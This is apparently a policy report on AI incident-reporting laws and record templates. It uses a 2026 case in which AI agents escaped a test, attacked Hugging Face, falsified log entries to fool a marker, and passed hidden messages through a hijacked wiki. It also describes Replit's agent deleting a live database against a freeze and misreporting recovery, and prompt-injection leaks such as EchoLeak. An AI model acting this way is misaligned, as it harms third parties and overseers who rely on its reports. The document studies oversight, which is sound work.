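The White House may be taking a similar approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on a software vendor's website, reports that the task force is urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This would resemble the FAA's waiver of penalties, but it would not protect companies from private lawsuits.

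The sceptics' best evidence is the rail scheme, which offered confidentiality but attracted about 3% of companies. They can also cite an analysis that attributed 90% of the reports in an FDA database on medical devices to manufacturers, whom the law obliges to report. However, the analysis cannot show how many reports manufacturers would have sent without the obligation. A study of data breaches is more persuasive. When American states required companies to report breaches to the state attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted encrypted data, so companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the key. Closing that loophole reduced complaints about data breaches by 13.1%.

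AI companies' behaviour supports both sides. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after their models break out of tests. Some have reported a good deal. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents. It did this without the protection of a safe harbour, so fear of liability does not always stop companies from reporting. But it made these disclosures two months after the attack on Hugging Face, while the public and several governments were watching. It is unclear what OpenAI would have disclosed under less scrutiny, or what less closely watched companies are withholding.

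The history of ASRS gives only limited support to the idea that protecting reporters is enough. American aviation has never relied on volunteers to report crashes, which operators must report by law. Even for lesser events, pilots value the FAA's waiver of penalties because the FAA might otherwise catch them and suspend their licences. A company that expects no penalty for a near miss gains nothing from a promise to waive one. Protection and compulsion therefore work better together than either side implies, with a duty to report serious harm and a protected, voluntary channel for the rest. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes one such proposal, which would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and leave reporting of near misses voluntary.

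Companies would still have to be willing to use the voluntary half. IAPS suggests that they pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments for as long as they take part in good faith. This would make it expensive to join and then report nothing, but a company, like the railroads, could still decline to join.

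## Laws that require AI developers to report incidents

A company that doesn't join a voluntary scheme may still have to report incidents by law. By December 2026, the European Union, China and California all required some AI developers to report certain failures, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Outside China, the laws mostly require reports only after serious harm, so it is hard to say whether any of them covered the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026.

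| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In force | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2027 or August 2028 | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; under a voluntary code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No routine publication |
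| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 | Anonymised annual summary from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 | Annual report from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | January 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from January 2029 |

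### Europe's two reporting duties

Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must report any serious incident to a national authority. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

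Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, the AI Act's reporting duty would cover indirect harm, such as when a doctor hurts a patient by acting on an AI system's wrong medical analysis, or when someone is refused a loan because of a flawed AI assessment. Where another law already requires equivalent reports, as for critical infrastructure, the draft limits the AI Act's reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights.

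The deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate, and the draft requires it to tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect the analysis. That rule is especially useful for software, because a developer can update every copy overnight and leave investigators without the version that failed.

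Companies do not have to do any of this yet. Article 73 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending now start on 2 December 2027. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed duties, and says the start date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028.

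The amendment delays only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it is not itself delayed, but the delayed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a provider has no high-risk system to report on.

The guidance does not seem to be final yet either. The Commission took comments on its draft until November 2025, and a notice in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidance among the Commission's tasks for 2026.

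The delay leaves time to address an objection raised in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026), that the draft assumes one system causes one event. When pricing algorithms at German petrol stations began reacting to one another, prices rose, although nobody had agreed to raise them and no single algorithm had failed. It is unclear which provider would have to report that, or when. The draft also sets out no way for users, researchers or whistleblowers to report incidents, though they may be the only people to notice a pattern across several companies' products.

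Article 55 of the EU AI Act is already in force and covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the article as requiring providers to keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 and says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

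The article sets no deadline in days. More precise deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine companies for supplying incomplete information.

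### Three American states, one definition

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or have started to. They must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
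2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

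Few events would meet this threshold. The theft of a complete frontier model would not be a critical safety incident unless somebody got hurt. Deepfake scams, invented court cases and most other events in public databases would not qualify either.

New York and Illinois adopted the same four parts (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), but they give companies much less time to report. New York allows 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, counted from when a company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, while California counts from the incident's discovery. The Illinois wording would make it harder for a company to postpone a report by continuing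 to investigate.

Companies do delay reporting incidents. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

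If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, companies in California and Illinois have 24 hours to tell an authority that can act on it, such as the police. New York also has a 24-hour rule, and its annual reports start in 2028, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a Wikipedia article on the law that is copied on Kris Yotam's wiki.

California and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised, combined information. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027. Because the threshold for reporting is so high, the state may have almost no incidents to summarise by then, and if the summary covers only one or two, readers may easily guess which developers were involved.

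Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. The penalty clause covers only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine under that clause. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU could fine a company of the same size about 15 times as much.

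From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor will check whether a company follows its published safety framework, which must explain how the company identifies critical safety incidents. An audit could therefore reveal that a company has few incidents to report because it does little to look for them.

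### China's rules

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only places with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. China's main duty concerns what a model produces. Under national measures from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public and discovers illegal content must stop the content, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report users who use the service for illegal activities.

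These rules apply even without injury or damage, so they cover many events that the American state laws leave out. But illegal content in China includes political speech that the government forbids. A count of Chinese reports would therefore include both safety failures and censorship, and comparing it with a European count would not make sense. The 2023 measures also exempt developers that do not offer their models to the public.

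Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious cases within a few hours. The rules are not specific to AI, but a company that runs an online chatbot would normally count as a network operator.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

A few days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena (2026), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, compared the event with the states' shared definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They ruled out the first three parts, which all require actual harm of a kind that had not occurred. Only the fourth part, on deception, remained, and it applies only if several conditions are all met.

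One condition is that the model deceived its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. In July it was unclear whether this condition was met, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside investigation in August partly resolved this by finding that agents had falsified log entries to fool an automated marker. But OpenAI's version of the test had no marker, so a lawyer for the company might argue that there was no monitoring to subvert.

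Another condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met because, although the agents were taking a test of hacking skill, the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company.

They find the last requirement, that the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But the law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out. How much that should raise the estimated risk of a disaster is a matter of judgement, and the company makes that judgement first.

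California officials took the narrower view and said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. Fischer and Presta concluded at the end of November that no breakout had yet clearly met the states' thresholds.

A state report would have added little in this case anyway. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July and announced it the next day, well within even a 72-hour deadline. The report needs only a few lines, and OpenAI's first announcement gave more detail than that. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report would leave out, including how hard the test environment was to escape and whether the company had seen similar incidents before.

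OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misusing internal systems in May, June and early July. These events injured no one, so the first and third parts of the definition could not apply, and it would have been even harder to argue that they showed an increased risk of catastrophe. A duty to report near misses might have alerted officials to the problem two months before the attack.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but specialists disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that it did, because the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably neither seriously harmed property nor breached fundamental rights. They add that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but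 that future incidents may not be.

The European notice at least led to further questions. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had asked companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reports that the office sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures about the summer's break-ins insufficient. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

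### Models that nobody has released

Another problem for the EU is that the AI Act may not cover the Hugging Face case. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

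The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The news service MLex (2026) collected several views on whether the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly sealed test and attacks a real company. The Commission said a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the EU should change the law if the exemption covers such escapes.

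Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thinks the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His reading is sensible. Tests are presumably exempt because they do not affect outsiders, and this test did. The Commission would also find it easier to argue that the Act applies to the few agents that ran on a public model.

The American state laws avoid this difficulty. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer has released it, and the report form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months. However, the state laws require reports only of almost catastrophic events. The EU requires reports of less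 serious harm but may not cover models that companies test in private. The attack on Hugging Face came close to being outside both sets of rules.

### The hijacked German wiki

OpenAI also reported to the EU an incident in which its agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the posts, according to TNW. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September 2026 and called it a case of misalignment. A Commission spokesman later said that the company had filed an incident report.

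The spokesman would not say when OpenAI had reported the takeover to the Commission. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". The takeover happened in the spring, and OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks before the company spoke publicly. Without the date of the report, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI told the Commission promptly and in confidence or only after the researchers had exposed the case.

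It is also unclear which rule required a report, and the report may have been effectively voluntary. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they did measurable harm, so neither the code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches nor its 15-day deadline for serious harm obviously applies. If the models were unreleased, the argument over the testing exemption would arise again.

The deadlines in the table start only when a company discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one. OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' posts, and so did the AI Office. California and Illinois reduce this problem slightly by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the researchers who found the wiki would have had to explain which of the four parts of the definition it met.

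### Proposals for wider duties

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, used the Hugging Face case to argue for seven changes to the American state and European rules. The table lists each change with one effect it might have had in that case.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Officials could have heard about the warnings in May, June and early July |
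| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The unreleased model would clearly have counted in the EU |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Investigators would not have needed OpenAI's invitation |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face might have identified the intruder sooner |
| Specify what data developers must keep | The transcripts might have had fewer gaps |
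| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | Perhaps little, since OpenAI disclosed the attack without one |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI could have checked whether its repairs worked |

The change to near misses would probably have the largest effect, because most of the other changes depend on someone having reported an event. It is also the hardest to write into law. An agent that tries to access something, is blocked, and gives up has arguably had a near miss, and agents do this constantly.

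Arnold and Llerena propose a different test, under which companies would report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but an incident would no longer have to involve either. Companies would also report the theft of a model, even if it hurt nobody.

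Arnold and Llerena's main argument is that the current definition makes a company decide whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophe has become more likely before it has to report an incident, although officials need the report to work that out. They would therefore require short reports about many events and use narrow definitions only for more burdensome disclosures. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to revise the list of reportable events, since behaviour that is startling this year may be routine the next.

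Arnold and Llerena are also concerned about where the reports go. California may share reports of critical safety incidents with the federal government, but its law does not similarly allow it to share the regular summaries about internal use. They think these summaries are among the most likely sources of information about national security, and that they are of little use to a state agency that cannot act on them.

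Dixon and Frase (2024) reviewed reporting systems in other fields for CSET. Their paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommends combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from ordinary citizens. The wiki case supports this recommendation, because people with no duty to report found what the company and the regulator had missed.

All the proposals for frontier developers leave out most of the AI in use. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's law written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to the risk from an agent. They would also consider how independently the agent acts, which tools it has and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models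 small enough to run on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

The state laws would not require anyone to report an attack by such a worm if the model behind it fell below the threshold. Even above the threshold, the developer of a model that people download and run themselves may never learn what it did. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that build agents on other companies' models and those that deploy them. That would cover far more incidents, but it would also impose duties on thousands of firms with no safety staff.

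### Objections to wider duties

Complying with the current American duties takes little work. A state report consists of a date, a reason and a short description, which is a trivial burden for a company with a billion-dollar computing budget. The EU's draft form for high-risk systems is much longer. An incident that triggered several laws at once would also have several deadlines and recipients, while the same engineers were trying to contain it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the incident is over, with periodic summaries for anything that does not need an urgent response.

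Vague triggers are a more serious problem. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, written before the Act took effect, treats getting companies to apply the word "serious" uniformly as the first difficulty in the procedure. Arnold and Llerena's test would be even vaguer, because a company would have to guess what officials already believe to know what would change their minds. A court could hardly fine a company for guessing wrong. The test might work better as a principle for regulators, who could use it to write a specific list of reportable events and update the list each year.

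Companies also worry about liability. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing reduces this worry a little, as do the exemptions from public-records requests. But those exemptions alone do not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over a report. Matias and Zhang write that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid incident reporting. A law that requires companies to report the incidents they find, but not to look for them, also favours the companies that look least.

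A broad duty to report could also overwhelm a regulator. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for break-ins, the first pass flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for every break-in it eventually confirmed. If a law made companies report every event that looked suspicious at first, a small state office would receive far more reports than its staff could read. The law could let companies investigate first, but the regulator would then again depend on their diligence and honesty. Combined reports could help. For instance, a company could report how many times its agents tried to leave their test environments that quarter and describe only the worst cases in full.

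### Plans in Washington and abroad

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, but older laws cover some of them. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. But if a company discovers alarming behaviour during a test and nobody loses money or data, it may have no clear duty to tell the public.

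A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers would have to report a dangerous capability even if no one had been hurt, and the bill would very probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. Another bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would create a single national standard for reporting potentially catastrophic incidents. Neither had become law by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

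Companies could meet some of their state duties by complying with a federal standard. California may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A company that chose this route and then failed to meet the federal standard would break California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on it. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes a similar option in New York. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits.

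The White House has so far relied on agreements and pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Officials have also told developers that they must disclose incidents, but the AI task force does not appear to have published its reporting process. Until it does, companies do not know which incidents they must report, how quickly, or what happens if they don't.

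The channel between the United States and China is at an even earlier stage. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed to hold talks on AI and that the US government had announced a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but neither government seems to have explained which incidents would be reported through the channel or who would receive the reports.

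## What an incident record needs to contain

A company can comply with a reporting law without helping others avoid the same failure. In California, a report of a critical safety incident needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. Officials could use the report to decide whether to call the company, but it doesn't have to include the detail engineers elsewhere would need to check their own systems for the same fault.

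### What people want to do with a record

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells some customers to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. To warn other pharmacies, officials need to know right away which product and version gave the advice, but they can learn the cause later. Engineers looking for the cause need the full conversations, the instructions and documents the model had received, and a list of recent changes to the system. Researchers comparing the case with others need records that use the same categories. To estimate how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice, they also need to know how many customers asked it about doses.

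Designing one form for all these purposes is hard. A warning issued only after a full investigation comes too late. Tick boxes make records easy to compare, but an unforeseen failure ends up under "other", where only a written description is useful. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon therefore want investigators to gather both structured and unstructured data.

Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on what AI incident reports are for. Some designers want enough detail to establish causes, while others only want to identify cases that deserve an investigation. Sidhu and colleagues suggest sending an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under one ID number. The initial report can then be quick and incomplete.

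### Comparing the templates

Several groups have proposed a standard list of fields for incident records. The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started with 88 criteria from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three of these systems and added 19 others.

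Only seven of these 29 criteria are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the incident, details about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date and the system's name and version are optional. This is reasonable for a form that anyone can fill in, since a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot may not know what software it runs. But a developer could also complete every compulsory field without identifying the product or the date it failed.

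*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a CSET paper, lists what an incident record should contain under a compulsory reporting scheme. The list covers near misses as well as harm, and includes the safeguards that were in place beforehand. Developers would also attach the standard documents that describe their models and training data, which Dixon and Frase compare to nutrition labels. None of the 12 existing databases and frameworks they examined contained everything on the list.

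The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, has fields for serial, batch and firmware numbers. These fields suit physical devices such as medical pumps better than chatbots. The provider first describes what went wrong and the likely cause, then adds the root cause in the final report.

In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) proposed 30 fields for an incident record. These include the software version, the severity of the incident and its cause, which they found had no fields in either the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository.

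The template by Sidhu and colleagues, from July 2026, is the most careful about uncertainty. The person reporting marks each date and number as known, estimated or unknown. The table compares the five templates on the fields that matter most for finding causes and estimating rates. "Included" means the template has the field but does not mark it as required or optional.

| Field | OECD | CSET | Commission | Agarwal and Nene | Sidhu and colleagues |
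|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | Optional | Included | Included | Included | Compulsory |
| Version of the system | Optional | In attached documents | Included | Included | Compulsory |
| Suspected cause | Compulsory (the system's role) | Included | Included | Included | Compulsory |
| Safeguards already in place | None | Included | None | None | Optional |
| Number of people harmed | Optional | Included | Users only | None | Optional |
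| Total use of the system | Rough size of deployment | None | None | None | None |
| Activity log | None, but supporting material could include it | None | None | None | None |

The Commission's field for the number of users affected could produce misleading answers. If a hiring program wrongly rejects 500 applicants at one firm, the user is arguably the firm, so a provider could enter either 1 or 500. Sidhu and colleagues avoid this by counting users and non-users separately.

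They also point out that the "end date" in European reports could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For example, a lender might correct a faulty credit model in an afternoon, but the people it turned down might go without a loan for months. Their template uses the day the system returned to normal, which is clear but leaves out how long the harm lasted. Dixon and Frase have a separate field for that.

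The Commission's other form is for the most capable general-purpose models. Its fields follow the voluntary code of practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A draft of that code required companies to describe the chain of events, as far as they could reconstruct it, and to analyse the root cause.

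None of the five templates in the table has a field for how often people used the system, whether the activity log still exists, or how hard anyone looked for similar failures. The last matters because a company that has searched millions of transcripts and found one incident knows much more about how often the failure happens than a company that heard about one incident by chance and looked no further.

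Requiring more fields can discourage reporting. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto argues that a voluntary form should allow as much information as possible but require as little as possible. Companies would then worry less about leaking secrets, and reporting would take less time. He would also let reporters disclose their identity only to the staff who run the database. Sidhu and colleagues require the reporter's first name and surname, which could deter employees who fear retaliation.

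Much of this conflict disappears if the requirements depend on who is reporting. It is fair to require the version and the dates from a developer, who can look them up in minutes, but a member of the public often can't. Dixon and Frase similarly propose a full form for companies and a short one for citizens that covers little more than what happened, where, and with which system.

### Finding the cause of an agent's failure

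Explaining an AI agent's failure takes a more detailed record than explaining a chatbot's. A chatbot's mistake may be visible in a single answer, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, read dozens of files and use several tools before anything goes wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation investigators use for human error and sorts the possible causes into three groups.

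System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same across tasks, including its training, the standing instructions its developer gives it, and its scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). A fault in any of these can affect all users at once. In May 2025, for example, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

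Contextual factors are specific to a particular task or setting, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with false information. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that normally looks up a person's past orders before giving advice. When too many requests arrive at once, the order system rejects some of them, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Tests run when there are few requests might miss this problem.

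Cognitive errors are failures in handling a task, and Ezell and colleagues divide them into four steps. Suppose an agent has to add card payments to a website:

- In an error of observation, it overlooks existing payment code and plans to write the same thing again.
- In an error of understanding, it does not work out that a subscription means charging the customer every month.
- In an error of decision-making, it builds its own form for card details although a safer ready-made one is available.
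- In an error of execution, it chooses a good plan but forgets to handle failed payments.

Ezell and colleagues use these categories to suggest hypotheses, which investigators then have to test. The word "cognitive" does not mean that the agent thinks like a person.

Causes from different groups often combine. If a web page contains hidden instructions and an agent follows them and sends out private data, the page is a contextual factor and the lack of a filter is a system factor. Recording the two separately is useful because different people can fix them. The developer can add a filter, and the customer can block the website.

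Ezell and colleagues also matched each group of causes to the evidence that could reveal it. The table simplifies their version.

| Evidence | Causes it can help to identify |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, records of changes to the system | System factors |
| The user's request, pages and files the agent read, the tools' versions, permissions and error messages | Contextual factors |
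| The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions | All three groups |
| The exact version and settings, and access for rerunning the model | All three groups |

Investigators depend almost entirely on the last two rows to identify cognitive errors, though the model's written reasoning can be misleading. Without the model's reasoning or actions, an investigator who has the user's request and a list of recent changes can learn a lot about the circumstances but very little about where the agent went wrong.

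The incident report would contain only part of this. Ezell and colleagues want it to include the exact version, non-sensitive settings, a basic description of the tools and a redacted log. Developers would keep the complete logs and documents and show them to investigators on request.

### A record of the Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the service. The failure is one of the better-documented of its kind because Lemkin described it on social media as it unfolded and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied in public. The table shows an incident record based on their statements, with each entry marked as Sidhu and colleagues suggest. "Known" means only that Lemkin or Masad said so.

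| Field | Public information | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Date | About 18 July 2025 | Estimated |
| Event | The agent deleted live data during a freeze on all changes | Known |
| System | Replit's coding agent | Known |
| Exact version and settings | Not established | Unknown |
| Access | The agent could change the live database, but its full permissions are unclear | Partly known |
| Safeguards | Lemkin had told it in writing to change nothing, and no technical barrier stopped it | Partly known |
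| Harm | One customer temporarily lost records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies | Known |
| Recovery | Lemkin restored the data after the agent had told him this was impossible | Known |
| Response | Masad apologised and announced automatic separation of test and live databases | Known |
| Activity log | Only the excerpts that Lemkin posted | Mostly unknown |
| Exposure | The number of sessions in which the agent had similar access | Unknown |

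This is enough to identify one root cause, which is that the agent was able to change the live database. Without that access, it could not have deleted the data. Replit's promised separation of the two databases addresses this directly, and other companies could copy it without knowing anything about the model. A short record can therefore be enough to prevent many repeats.

It does not explain why the agent ignored the freeze, and that matters wherever an agent needs access to live data to do its job. At least five explanations fit the public facts:

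1. The session had gone on so long that the instruction to change nothing was no longer in the text the model could see.
2. The model saw the instruction but misread the state of the database, and thought there was nothing left to lose.
3. It understood the freeze and went ahead anyway.
4. It meant to run a harmless command and ran a destructive one.
5. The database tool gave no warning that the command would erase data.

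The first four correspond roughly to errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and the fifth is a contextual factor. Each needs a different fix. Repeating the instruction before every command would help with the first but probably not with the third. Only a technical barrier is reliable there. A clearer warning from the tool would help with the fourth and fifth.

The agent wrote that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. But it gave this reason only when Lemkin questioned it afterwards, and it was wrong about whether he could recover the data.

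The complete log would probably rule out some of the explanations. If it contained everything the model received just before the fatal command, investigators could see whether that still included the freeze. The tool's records would show any warning. To separate misunderstanding from deliberate disregard, investigators would probably have to rerun the same version of the model from that point many times with varied instructions, as Anthropic did with its own break-ins.

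Ezell and colleagues had a similar problem with EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot with a specially written email. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's hidden commands from its user's requests, or had recognised them as an attacker's and followed them anyway.

### One incident, a thousand victims, a million users

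The last row of the Replit table is the hardest for outsiders to fill in. Without it, nobody can tell whether the agent deletes a database once in a thousand sessions or once in ten million.

An incident record needs to give the number of incidents, the number of people harmed and the number exposed. Suppose a faulty update to a health app reaches a million users and harms 1,000 of them. An engineer counting distinct faults needs to know that this was one incident, while a regulator judging the damage needs to know that it harmed 1,000 people. A user deciding whether to trust the app needs the share of users harmed, which is 0.1%. If another app also harmed 1,000 people but had only 20,000 users, each user was 50 times as likely to be harmed, but a record that gives only the number of victims would make the two apps look equally dangerous.

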